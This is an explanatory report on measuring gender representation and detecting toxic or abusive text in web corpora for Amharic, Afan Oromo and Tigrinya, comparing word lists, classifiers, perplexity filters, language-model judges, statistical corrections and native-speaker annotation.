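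The labels also show that scripture can't be the whole explanation. In the Amharic and Tigrinya parts of NLLB, most of the frequent names were religious, and scripture mostly names men. But the benchmarks contained few religious names, and the names in them were just as heavily male. MAFAND, which had the lowest share of women, consists of news. A developer who replaced all the religious text in a corpus with news might therefore end up with no more women than before.

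The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. They appear to be simple shares of the names that speakers labelled, although the three bands represent very different numbers of names. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has 150 frequent names, 1,000 less frequent ones and 10,000 rare ones, and that women have 10%, 20% and 30% of them. Women would have 65 of the 350 names in the team's sample, or 19%, but 29% of all the different names in the corpus. If the names in the three bands appeared on average 1,000, 40 and 3 times, women would have only 15% of the mentions. "The share of female names" can therefore mean several things. Someone worried about what a system learns would probably care most about mentions, since a name that appears 10,000 times affects training more than one that appears twice.

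Counting names also misses every woman whom the text mentions without naming, such as "the minister's wife" or "a nurse from Mekelle". It also does not measure how a text treats the people it names. An article that humiliates a named actress raises the share of female names as much as one that reviews her film.

### Reading gender from verbs

In Amharic and Tigrinya, most verbs show the gender of their subject, so counting verbs covers many people whom a count of names leaves out. Nigatu and colleagues counted these verbs with HornMorpho (Gasser, 2011), a program that splits words in all three languages into their parts.

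Amharic and Tigrinya verbs are difficult to search for because their parts are interwoven. A verb has a root, usually of three consonants, and a pattern that puts vowels between the consonants and sometimes doubles one. The Amharic root *s-b-r* ("break") can combine with about 50 patterns. Prefixes and suffixes then mark the subject, tense, object and negation.

HornMorpho handles this with finite-state transducers. A transducer is a network of steps that reads a word from start to end and writes out an analysis. Each step can add a grammatical fact, such as "feminine subject" or "negative". If a new fact contradicts an earlier one, the program abandons that path and tries another. The paths that reach the end of the word are the possible analyses.

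One of Gasser's examples is the Amharic verb written roughly *yemmatisseddebewm*, "who (she) is also not insulted". HornMorpho finds its root, *s-d-b* ("insult"), and identifies the verb as passive and negative, with a feminine singular subject. Here a prefix marks the gender, but in the past tense the ending does, as in *temarech* ("she learned").

HornMorpho needs a list of known roots to do this well. The version Gasser describes has 4,112 verb roots for Afan Oromo and 1,851 for Amharic, but only 602 for Tigrinya. It can guess unknown Amharic and Tigrinya roots from the pattern of consonants, but it may return as many as 15 analyses for a single Tigrinya verb, often with only one real root among them.

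Gasser tested HornMorpho on 200 verbs in each of two languages and found two errors in Amharic and eight in Tigrinya. He had not yet tested Afan Oromo, partly because writers differ over when to double a letter. The impressive Amharic and Tigrinya results measure whether the program lists every possible analysis and no impossible ones. It does not rank the analyses or use the rest of the sentence.

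This matters because the audit needed one analysis per word, so when HornMorpho returned several, Nigatu and colleagues took the first. They give the example of ግዛት (*gizat*), which can mean "territory" but which the program sometimes analysed as a verb meaning "you should buy from her" or "you should rule her". Other verbs are ambiguous about gender itself, because in some Amharic and Tigrinya tenses the prefix for "she" is the same as the prefix for "you" when addressing a man. Only the sentence shows which one the writer meant. Gasser's error rates therefore don't apply to the audit's counts, which are surely less accurate.

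*Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey, lists newer tools that use neural networks. These mainly split words into their parts, which would not by itself reveal the gender of the subject.

HornMorpho is also slow. The team ran it once on each distinct word and stopped after 260,000 Amharic words, which took 28 hours, and 300,000 Tigrinya words, which took 20. Their figures for NLLB therefore cover only part of its vocabulary. A verb that appears 50,000 times counts the same as one that appears once, so the figures do not show how often a reader or a system in training would encounter a feminine verb.

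Most verbs were masculine in every corpus and language. The gap between masculine and feminine verbs reached 72 percentage points, or about 86% to 14%. The gap was wider in Amharic and Tigrinya than in Afan Oromo.

Program errors probably do not explain this gap. The team checked the 20 most frequent verbs in each corpus by hand and found that the program mislabelled neutral words as feminine more often than as masculine. The rule about short words may also have removed slightly more masculine words than feminine ones. For example, it drops ሄደ (*hede*, "he went"), which has two characters, but keeps ሄደች (*hedech*, "she went"), which has three. Correcting both problems would probably widen the gap.

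Grammar better explains part of the gap between masculine and feminine counts. Amharic generally uses masculine verbs for things that have no sex, so "the law changed" and "the meeting ended" normally count as masculine. Tigrinya uses masculine verbs for mixed groups of women and men. Religious text adds many verbs whose subject is God, who is grammatically masculine. FLORES and HornMT provide further evidence because they contain the same sentences in all three languages. If Amharic and Tigrinya show a wider gap than Afan Oromo in these datasets, the difference must come from the grammar, the translators or the program.

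Research on Spanish suggests a better way to count. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024), Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues used a large language model to find every noun and pronoun in a sentence, decide whether it referred to a person, and identify its grammatical gender. They counted only the words for people, which excluded nouns such as *mesa* (table, feminine) and *libro* (book, masculine). In four Spanish datasets, they found four to six masculine words for every feminine one.

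The upper end of that range is about the same as the widest gap among the verbs, even though the range leaves out objects, so the grammatical gender of objects is probably not the only cause of such large gaps. But grammar also affects the Spanish figures in another way. Spanish uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, and Derner and colleagues deliberately counted those plurals as masculine. In English translations of the same datasets, the ratio was only between 1:1 and 3.5:1. The comparison is imperfect because they used a short list of words such as "he" and "woman" for English, but it suggests that the same content can look much more male in one language than in another.

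A similar count for Amharic or Tigrinya would need a language model that reliably identifies the subject of each verb. Current models may well be good enough, but someone would first have to check their answers against those of native speakers, ideally on web text as well as clean benchmark sentences.

### Counting words for women and men

A list of gendered nouns takes much less work to build than a program such as HornMorpho, and researchers can extend it to many languages. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) does this for 55 languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Ganda but none of the three in the Ethiopian and Eritrean audit.

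The word list began with about ten common English nouns in each of three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the list, moved words to another class where necessary, and added other forms of each word. Software then counts the matches in a text and divides the count by the total number of words. The sentence "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count, for "mother".

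On average across languages, masculine nouns were more common than feminine nouns in all three collections examined. In a sample of Common Crawl, masculine nouns made up 0.260% of words and feminine nouns 0.212%. This gap is far smaller than the one Nigatu and colleagues found for names and verbs.

The result is reversed in the English version of FLORES, where 0.121% of words were feminine nouns and 0.065% were masculine. The Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya versions are translations of the same English sentences, and over 80% of the names in them are male. Both results can be true, because a text may name men but refer to women as "mother" or "wife". Such a text would have few female names but many feminine nouns. However, the English sample had only about 23,000 words, so the percentages represent roughly 28 feminine nouns and 15 masculine ones. A few sentences about one family could account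 for the difference.

Comparing languages is even riskier. Counted with the same word lists, the Maltese version of FLORES has almost four times as many feminine nouns as masculine ones, while the Belarusian version has nearly three times as many masculine as feminine, even though both are translations of the same text. Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the figures across languages, because the lists are not exact equivalents and languages divide text into words differently.

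They also found specific causes of error. The Vietnamese word *ba* means both "father" and "three", so ordinary numbers raise the masculine count. The Spanish *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents". Translators introduced some of the other differences, and these are worth finding. An English headline about a shark that injured a 13-year-old did not give the child's sex, but the Spanish and Catalan translators made the child a boy.

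An Amharic list would need many forms of each word. The published topics alone contain separate entries for "women", "woman's" and "the woman". Muller and colleagues had a similar problem with Estonian, where the list grew to seven times the average length. Translators would find the work tedious, but they could probably list about 30 nouns in all their forms in a few days.

For Meta's speech translation system, Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *SeamlessM4T*, applied the approach only to English data and added pronouns such as "he" and "her" to the nouns. Masculine words were more common in most of the datasets. The researchers caution that results from such a short list may not hold for other nouns, such as occupations.

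The English list could also help with NLLB, where every Amharic sentence is paired with a translation, usually in English. When an Amharic verb ending is the only sign of a woman, a correct English translation will normally use "she". Counting pronouns on the English side would therefore be an easy, rough check on the verb counts. The check would be unreliable where the pairs do not match or where the English is machine-translated and may have the wrong pronoun.

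A list of this kind cannot find demeaning text, because it counts "mother" the same way in a tribute and in an insult and includes no slurs for women.

### Measuring what women are associated with

Topics provide only indirect evidence of stereotypes, and counts of names, verbs and nouns provide none. Nigatu and colleagues tried to measure associations more directly with SemAxis, a method based on word embeddings. Word embeddings are vectors like the ones Meta's team used to match sentences, but each represents a single word, and software learns it from the words that appear near that word.

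SemAxis uses pairs of opposites, such as "strong" and "weak". Subtracting the vector for "weak" from the one for "strong" gives an axis that runs from weak to strong. The software then calculates how closely the vector for another word, such as "woman", aligns with this axis. If "woman" came out nearer to "weak" and "man" nearer to "strong", that would be evidence of a stereotype, even if no sentence in the corpus said that women are weak.

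The method comes with 732 pairs of English opposites, which the team translated into Amharic and looked for in three corpora. Both words of a pair must appear in the text to form an axis, and the team found only 43 complete pairs in NLLB, 30 in FLORES and 21 in HornMT. They then tried 45 pairs of their own that did appear in the data, but the results were not promising. They did not try the method on Afan Oromo or Tigrinya, for which they had even less text.

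The translations seem a likelier cause of the missing pairs than a shortage of text. The Amharic part of NLLB is about 8,000 times the size of FLORES but contained only 13 more pairs, and it should have contained far more if the problem were mainly a shortage of text. An English adjective may need a phrase of several words in Amharic, or the dictionary form may be rare because writers nearly always add an ending. If so, a search using a list of opposites that Amharic speakers wrote from scratch, with all the usual endings, might find many more pairs in the existing text. The results might still not be useful, given how poorly the team's own 45 pairs did.

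## Detecting toxic sentences automatically

Topics and name counts describe a corpus as a whole. Measuring or removing abuse requires judging individual sentences, and with 16 million of them, software must do most of the judging. This software can have low recall, meaning it misses many harmful sentences, or low precision, meaning many of the sentences it flags are harmless. In low-resourced languages both are often poor, and often nobody has measured either.

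### Word lists

The simplest detector looks for words from a list. Toxicity-200 is the set of word lists behind the NLLB filter, and ETOX is a program that matches them against text. Half of the 200 lists have 143 entries or fewer. The shortest has 36, while the Czech list has 2,534, mostly because Czech words take many endings.

Meta's team gave its translators the meaning and register of each English entry and asked them to add inflected forms. The translators could also add about forty insults that have no English equivalent. The team acknowledges that the lists are still biased towards American English, and that translators sometimes translated every entry, even insults that don't exist in their own language. An Amharic list made this way probably covers English insults better than Amharic ones.

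ETOX flags a listed word only if it has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on both sides. This stops it from flagging harmless words that contain a short insult, but it also makes it miss insults with a prefix or ending attached. In Amharic, ቤት (*bet*) is "house", ቤቱ (*betu*) is "the house" and ከቤቱ (*kebetu*) is "from the house". An entry for *bet* would match neither of the other forms, and insults take the same prefixes and endings.

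Spelling causes further misses. Several Ge'ez letters that once stood for different sounds now sound the same in Amharic, so people write "sun" as either ፀሐይ or ጸሀይ. A developer can fix this by replacing each group of same-sounding letters with a single letter before matching. Deliberate misspellings are harder to catch, and Meta's team did not ask its translators to list them. Matching can also flag harmless sentences, because many insults are ordinary words, such as the names of animals. The team replaced some of these with short phrases that are more clearly abusive.

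*No Language Left Behind* tested the lists on English Wikipedia comments that people had labelled, 13.8% of which were toxic. The English list found 71.4% of the toxic comments (recall), and 62.8% of the comments it flagged were toxic (precision). The team had no labelled comments in most other languages, so it machine-translated the English ones. Averaged over languages with fairly good translations, recall fell to 22.8% and precision to 56.0%. Some of this fall may come from the translations, because a system can soften an insult into words that are not on the list. But the average leaves out the languages with the worst translations, where the lists are probably no better.

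False alarms were rarer in the other languages, at 2.6% of harmless comments compared with 6.6% in English. This doesn't show that the lists for those languages are better, since an empty list would raise no false alarms. The filter for NLLB's training data also uses the lists, but it acts only when one side of a pair has at least two more listed terms than the other. In the average language, only 3.2% of toxic comments contained two or more listed terms.

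*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* later had native speakers check ETOX's flags in eight languages. None of the flags in Spanish or Catalan were wrong, but 5.9% were wrong in Kinyarwanda, 35.8% in Western Persian and 59.2% in Simplified Chinese. The text consisted of translated template sentences that repeat the same few words, so one bad word-list entry could account for much of a language's errors. The researchers had dropped Igbo and Pangasinan because their lists were too inaccurate, and 27 other languages, including Bengali and Hindi, because the software could not separate words reliably. The published error rates therefore come from some of the better lists.

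ETOX did worse in a test on natural speech. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had native speakers label short audio clips in 30 languages, including Swahili but not Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya. They then ran ETOX on automatic transcripts. In Swahili, it found 15% of the toxic clips, and 7% of the clips it flagged were toxic. Since about 6% of all the Swahili clips were toxic, flagging clips at random would have been right almost as often. In Urdu and Mandarin, ETOX found no toxic clips. Transcription errors surely explain some of this, but the researchers had also used ETOX to help choose the clips, which should have raised its recall.

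Even in English, ETOX had a recall of 31% and a precision of 40%. Mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" caused many of the false alarms, probably because native speakers often did not consider them toxic. Removing these words from the word list would improve the score, but ETOX would then miss "The woman at the bus office is a lazy fool".

One advantage of word lists is that a speaker of the language can see why a sentence was flagged and correct the entry. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a study of reducing toxicity in translations, used ETOX partly for this transparency, but called its inability to detect toxicity outside the listed words a "huge shortcoming".

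### Resemblance to known harmful text

Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, looked for adult and harmful pages in the English part of OSCAR, one of the web corpora described earlier. They first tried classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Those trained on tweets scored around 90% on other tweets, but two of them flagged 75% and 79% of a gigabyte of web text as harmful. A classifier trained on web pages still flagged 65%, so filtering with any of these three would have removed most of the corpus.

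The researchers then tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a word given the words before it. If the model assigns every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Developers usually train the model on clean text such as Wikipedia and discard pages with high perplexity. Jansen and colleagues instead trained a model on 23,702 pages tagged as adult and flagged any page with a perplexity below 13.51.

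This method scored 99% on the test set and flagged about 1% of the gigabyte of web text, which is much more believable. But it did badly on unfamiliar pages. It found all 28 pages tagged as adult in a file that had supplied some of the training pages, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. It also flagged 1,225 other pages in the second file, which nobody checked.

The low threshold may explain the difference. Ordinary prose is far less predictable than a perplexity of 13.51 implies, so the model may mainly have detected near-copies of pages in its training data. If so, the method suits pornographic spam that many sites repeat, but would miss newly written insults.

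Detecting toxic sentences this way is also not currently feasible for Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya. The version of OSCAR that the researchers used had 2.6 GB of adult-tagged text in English but only 11 KB in Amharic, and their list has no entry for Afan Oromo or Tigrinya. A Ge'ez character takes three bytes, so 11 KB is about 4,000 characters, or a page or two. An early English trial used over a thousand times as much text and still scored only 78%.

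### Classifiers that work across languages

Training a classifier for each language would take thousands of labelled sentences in each. Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, covers only seven languages, none of them African in origin. Costa-jussà and colleagues tried to avoid the need for labelled data in every language by using an encoder that turns sentences into vectors, like the one Meta's team used to match sentences across languages. They trained a small classifier on these vectors rather than on the words. If the classifier learns from English examples which region of the vector space contains insults, it should recognise an Amharic insult that lands in the same region.

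Automatic detection works surprisingly well on average. Using transcripts, a classifier trained only on English and Spanish scored toxic clips higher than harmless ones 78% of the time in the other 28 languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding training examples from those languages raised the figure to 80%.

In Swahili the figures were only 66% and 67%, so labelled Swahili examples helped very little. This suggests that the problem is the transcripts or the encoder rather than a shortage of labels. When the classifier was set so that one flag in ten was right, it found 46% of the toxic Swahili clips. That is clearly better than ETOX, but a person would still have to check the flags and discard the false ones.

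The encoder accepts text in 200 languages, so this classifier could score the Amharic in NLLB today, but without Amharic test data, no one would know whether the scores were accurate. Datasets of abuse labelled by native speakers, such as AfriHate and ALTO, could provide this test data.

### Translating into English first

Another approach is to translate a corpus into English and run an English detector on it. For NLLB, this seems to take almost no extra work, because most pairs already include English text.

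The evidence on how well this works is indirect and not very encouraging. To choose clips in languages that Detoxify does not support, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran it on the matching English text, which they justified with a check on Spanish. About 25% of the Spanish clips whose English counterpart had a high toxicity score appear to have been toxic, compared with 19% of all the labelled Spanish clips, so the English score helped only a little. The pairs were mined, so some of the English sentences may not have been translations.

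A fresh translation avoids mismatched pairs but introduces new errors. Translation systems sometimes soften an insult and sometimes add one, as when Meta's system turned a Wolof sentence about biological clocks into one about "self-absorbed idiots". The detector would then flag the Wolof sentence because of a translation error. Insults that depend on local history may also become harmless in English, because they rely on what readers know about a name or a place. Current translation systems are better than the one in this example, but anyone using the English scores should still compare them with native speakers' labels first.

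### Large language models as judges

A researcher can define hate speech in a prompt to a large language model, add a few examples and ask the model to classify each sentence. This needs no further training, and in principle the model can recognise sarcasm and insinuation.

In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models from five families: DeepSeek, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3, Mistral and Qwen. They collected comments on TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures who are often targets of abuse, and expert speakers labelled the comments. The test had 500 hateful and 500 harmless comments for each of five language categories. The models received instructions in English and six labelled examples in the language of the comments, and judged the comments without translating them.

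The table shows the percentage of comments that four of the models labelled correctly. "Mixed" means English combined with one of the three Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Guessing would label about 50% correctly.

| Model | English | Mixed | Afan Oromo | Amharic | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 90.5 | 58.3 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 78.0 | 58.6 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
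| Mistral-7B | 67.5 | 57.3 | 49.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 |

These models did no better than chance in the three languages, but their errors differed. GPT-4o flagged few Amharic comments, and those it flagged were about as likely to be harmless (103) as hateful (107). Mistral-7B flagged nearly everything, including 486 of the 500 harmless Amharic comments.

Mistral-7B nevertheless had the best Amharic score on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

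F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Mistral-7B had an F1 of 67.3% on this test. A program that labels every comment as hateful would have an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Mistral-7B's F1 alone is therefore weak evidence that it had learned any Amharic.

Ibrahim and colleagues also conclude that larger models often do worse in these languages. This conclusion is less certain, because they ran the largest models in compressed form to fit their hardware, and compression may have caused the drop. Some published figures also look like copying errors. For example, DeepSeek-7B and a compressed LLaMA 3 model have identical scores in Tigrinya and in English.

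These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better. The platforms' terms prevented the researchers from releasing the comments, so others cannot simply rerun the test. A new test using a few hundred NLLB sentences, labelled by speakers of each language, would not take long to build and would be more relevant to corpora than one using video comments.

Running even a good model on a whole corpus would be expensive. Developers might prefer to run a cheaper detector first and use the model to check only the sentences that the detector flags. This would improve precision, but it would not recover toxic sentences that the detector missed.

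### Hostility without rude words

A sentence can be toxic even when every word in it is harmless. Most readers would understand the accusation in this invented remark about a colleague: "She got her promotion the way women always get promotions." No word list could catch it without also flagging every other sentence about promotions. A model trained on pornographic pages would miss it too, because it doesn't resemble the text on those pages.

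Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this weakness. ETOX found over 80% of the clips with profanity but did poorly on hate speech and on threats or bullying. An example in their instructions to the people who labelled the clips shows why threats are difficult. A speaker remarks that it would be a shame if something happened to the listener's family, which is a threat because of its effect on the listener.

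Classifiers can detect politely worded toxic remarks better if their training data contains enough of them with the right labels. This is hard to achieve because researchers often choose what to label by searching for rude words or high toxicity scores. The resulting data contains many insults with swearing and few without, so a classifier trained on it learns to rely on the swearing. Translating a polite toxic remark into English does not help, since a faithful translation is just as polite.

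Language models seem the most promising option, because an instruction can describe the insinuation directly. When labelling comments, Ibrahim and colleagues recorded whether the abuse took the form of a slur, a stereotype or irony. But they asked the models only whether a comment was hateful, and their published scores do not separate these forms.

Other stereotypes, such as the earlier example about a good wife and her husband's dinner, are not hostile, and a toxicity detector that ignores them is working as intended. A low toxicity score is therefore no evidence that a corpus is free of stereotypes about women. Finding them requires a separate check, such as whether a sentence assigns a trait or duty to women in general.

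### One corpus, two answers

Because detectors are built to flag different things, the choice of detector can largely determine how toxic a corpus appears. On the clips that Costa-jussà and colleagues labelled, the correlation between ETOX and Detoxify was only 0.26, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found a far more striking difference in large English corpora. They used both a taxonomy (a word list sorted into categories) and a classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter text. The table shows the percentage of documents that each method marked as toxic and the median document length in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

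| Corpus | Classifier | Word taxonomy | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 5.75% | 0.01% | 227 |
| mC4, English part (web pages) | 6.09% | 0.15% | 397 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 16.47% | 13.8% | 634 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 9.56% | 17.0% | 4,582 |

Of the 365 million documents in C4, the classifier marked about 21 million as toxic and the taxonomy fewer than 40,000. The counts differ mainly because C4's developers had already deleted pages containing words from a list of obscene terms. Searching again with a similar list was bound to find very little, but the classifier still found sentences that it considered toxic. In one category of offensive terms, the taxonomy had 47 matches in C4, compared with 3.55 million in OpenWebText, which is a twentieth of the size. The English part of mC4, whose developers also excluded pages with listed words, shows the same pattern.

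This does not mean that 5.75% is the true figure. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and one flagged sentence was enough to mark a whole document. C4's documents average about 420 tokens, or perhaps 20 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.3% of harmless sentences, the share of harmless 20-sentence documents with at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.997²⁰ = 5.8%

A very small error rate could produce the entire result. Nobody checked how many of the flagged sentences were toxic, so the true figure could be well below the classifier's.

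Length probably also helps explain why scientific papers ranked as the most toxic corpus by taxonomy. A paper twenty times as long as a web page has many more chances to contain a listed word, and papers on medicine or prejudice use such words for good reasons. C4 looks over a thousand times cleaner than a collection of scientific papers when measured by word list, but less than twice as clean when measured by classifier.

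The same word list can give different results depending on the matching rule. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a searchable index of the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in FineWeb-2, a web corpus. An index records which documents contain each word, so a search does not have to read the whole corpus. They searched 1.5 terabytes of text for slurs and insults, and most searches took a fraction of a second.

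In Swiss German, by far the smallest of the four, an exact search found an average of 15 matches per term. Allowing different word endings raised the average to 210, and a "fuzzy" search, which also accepts words that differ by a letter or two, raised it to 520. The highest average for the larger languages was 9,382, just under 10,000, which suggests that the software stopped counting at 10,000. If so, the figures cannot show which language has more slurs.

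The researchers did not check how many matches were abusive, and their examples suggest that some were not. A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" found a dictionary entry and a mug for sale. In a separate English corpus, a search for a derogatory term for transgender people found an article urging readers not to use the term and the website of an investment firm with a similar name.

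An index like this would be useful for low-resourced languages, whose corpora are small enough to index on an ordinary computer. Fuzzy search would need care in the Ge'ez script, though, because changing a single character can easily produce an unrelated word, as with the Amharic words for "woman" (ሴት, *set*) and "house" (ቤት, *bet*).

### From flags to a true rate

Because harmful sentences are usually rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose that 0.3% of the 16.14 million Amharic sentences in NLLB are harmful, and that a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. That would be a good result for any language.

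| | Sentences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 48,420 | 38,736 |
| Harmless | 16,091,580 | 321,832 |
| Total | 16,140,000 | 360,568 |

Only 38,736 of the 360,568 flagged sentences, or about 11%, are toxic. The detector flags 2.23% of the corpus, so reporting this as the share of toxic text would overstate the true share more than sevenfold. Deleting every flagged sentence would remove about eight harmless sentences for each toxic one.

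The true rate is recoverable if the detector's error rates are known. The flagged share q consists of correct flags and false alarms:

q = pr + (1 − p)f

Here p is the true rate, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless sentences that the detector wrongly flags. Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, (0.02234 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.003, which is the 0.3% assumed at the start. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

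The formula gives an accurate estimate only if f, the false-alarm rate, is accurate. If the true rate is 2%, using 2.2% would lower the estimate from 0.3% to 0.04%, and using 1.8% would raise it to 0.55%. Measuring a 2% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 19,000 harmless sentences with reliable labels, which few low-resourced languages have.

Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. The next table applies the error rates Meta's team measured for its word lists to hypothetical corpora.

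| | English | Average other language | Average other language, ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Flagged | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

With equal amounts of harmful text, English looks two and a half times as toxic, almost entirely because its word list wrongly flags more harmless text. Even when the other language has ten times as much harmful text, its list flags less than half the share of text that the English list does. Error rates on web pages will differ from those on Wikipedia comments, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal across languages. A ranking of languages by raw flags may therefore mostly reflect differences between their word lists.

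### What a small sample can rule out

Reading a random sample avoids these problems, as long as the readers know the language and agree on what counts as harmful. But when a small sample contains nothing harmful, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the whole corpus doesn't either.

Suppose a speaker reads 100 random sentences from the Amharic corpus and finds no abuse. If the true rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

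p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

Even if a sample of 100 sentences contains no toxic ones, the rate in the whole corpus could therefore be nearly 3%, or about 480,000 sentences in a corpus of 16.14 million. In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, for example, volunteers read at most 100 lines per corpus, so finding no pornography in one language's sample is weak evidence that the corpus has none.

If a sample contains no harmful sentences, the upper limit on their rate in the corpus is roughly 3 divided by the number of sentences read. A clean sample of about 1,000 sentences, which a speaker could read in a day, rules out a rate above 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 sentences, and at that rate the corpus would still contain about 1,600 harmful ones.

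Sampling works better with a detector. Speakers can read a few hundred flagged sentences and count the harmful ones to measure the detector's precision directly. In the earlier example, 500 flagged sentences would contain about 54 harmful ones, enough for a fair estimate and a useful collection of examples.

Recall is much harder to measure. The detector in the example misses 9,684 harmful sentences, but they are among 15.8 million unflagged ones, so a speaker who read 1,000 unflagged sentences would probably find one or none. If the speaker found none, the detector could still have missed around 47,000 harmful sentences.

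## Labelling abuse of women with native speakers

Most low-resourced languages have little or no labelled text on abuse of women with which to train and test detectors. A team that wants some has to find candidates, write definitions, recruit native speakers and decide what to do when they disagree. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, did this for Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, together with civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. (Arabic and French have plenty of labelled text, but very little of it is in these varieties.)

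### Finding abuse to label

Abuse of women is too rare to collect by labelling a random sample of posts, although that would be the fairest starting point. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the Kenyan part of HateDay, a sample of posts representative of one day on Twitter, and found 17 cases among 45,000 posts. At that rate, someone would have to label about 638,000 posts to find 241 cases, the number in their Swahili test data. One person spending ten seconds on each post would need about 220 working days.

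The true rate may be higher, because HateDay's labels cover hate speech, which is narrower than the abuse that ALTO covers. The 704 Swahili posts that the team took from HateDay also included 17 abusive ones (2.4%), perhaps the same 17. Even at that rate, finding 241 cases would take about 10,000 posts, and ALTO's annotators labelled only 1,042 in Swahili.

The team instead asked the public to forward abuse they had seen to tiplines that its partners ran on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger. People can recognise and report abuse that contains no rude words. But they have to know about a tipline and choose to use it, and engagement varied a lot between regions. The partners therefore also listed keywords, and the team searched X for them. This produced 8,710 texts in Arabic, 5,628 in French and 4,798 in Swahili.

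Keyword searches find abuse efficiently but make it look more common than it is. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for Tigrinya in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*. They expanded a few seed words into a list of 8,728 by using word embeddings to find words that appear in similar contexts. Of the YouTube comments they chose with this list, 65.2% were abusive, compared with 14.3% of a random control group. Few teams include such a control, and without one nobody can tell how much of the abuse in a dataset is due to the search.

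The keywords also influence whom the abuse seems to target. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages. Their annotators labelled 7,479 tweets in Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya as hateful, but recorded gender as a target in only 27, none of them in Tigrinya. For *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia*, Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues (2024) searched X, Telegram and Facebook in the same three languages and English, and women and girls were the most common target in their data, at 21%.

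Much of this gap probably comes from the search keywords. Ibrahim and colleagues took some of their 2,058 keywords from interviews with women in Ethiopian public life, and 49.4% of the list concerned gender. AfriHate's keywords included controversial local topics, and its annotators could choose "politics" as a target, so an attack on a female politician may be labelled as political. Neither figure measures how often people abuse women in these languages.

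Keywords can also fail because a word's meaning varies by region. One Hausa word in the AfriHate search means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Partly because of words like this, most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot sample were harmless, so the team asked annotators to pick out likely abuse before labelling began.

### Letting a model choose what to label

ALTO's budget allowed about 1,000 labels per language, so the team used active learning. Annotators label a small batch, a model trains on it, and its predictions for the remaining texts help determine the next batch.

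For the first batch, software grouped texts by similarity and drew from different groups. From the third batch on, the team trained a language model on the labels so far and looked for texts that confused it. It measured this with normalised entropy:

E(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log k

Here k is the number of possible labels, and each p is the probability that the model gives to one of them. With two labels, a text that the model considers 50% likely to be abusive scores 1, and a text at 95% scores 0.29. Choosing the texts with high scores therefore selects borderline cases, such as an insult that might be a joke between friends.

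The team combined this with diversity sampling, which selects texts unlike those the model already knows, such as posts in new slang. It looked for them by measuring how strongly the last layer of the model responded to each text. (The published description leaves it unclear whether the team picked the strongest responses or the weakest.)

Active learning can still miss abuse that the model confidently considers harmless. A politely worded insult that scores 2% for abuse has low entropy, so an annotator would see it only through diversity sampling or by luck. Muhammad and colleagues, in the AfriHate paper, call the method "not ideal" for hate speech in under-resourced African languages. They do not go into detail, but a model that knows little Swahili may be uncertain because it has never seen a word, whether or not the text is borderline. The concern is fair, but having annotators read 10,000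 posts to avoid this problem would expose them to far more text for the same number of useful examples.

### Deciding what counts as abuse

ALTO's annotators first decided whether a text was about women, girls or other vulnerable gender or sexual identities, whether or not it was harmful. They then looked for harm, using broad categories and subcategories.

| Broad category | Finer categories |
|---|---|
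| Harassment and hate speech | Open insults; covert hostility, such as stereotypes and condescension; treating women as objects or less than human; sexual harassment |
| Threats and incitement | Physical violence; sexual violence; asking God to harm someone |
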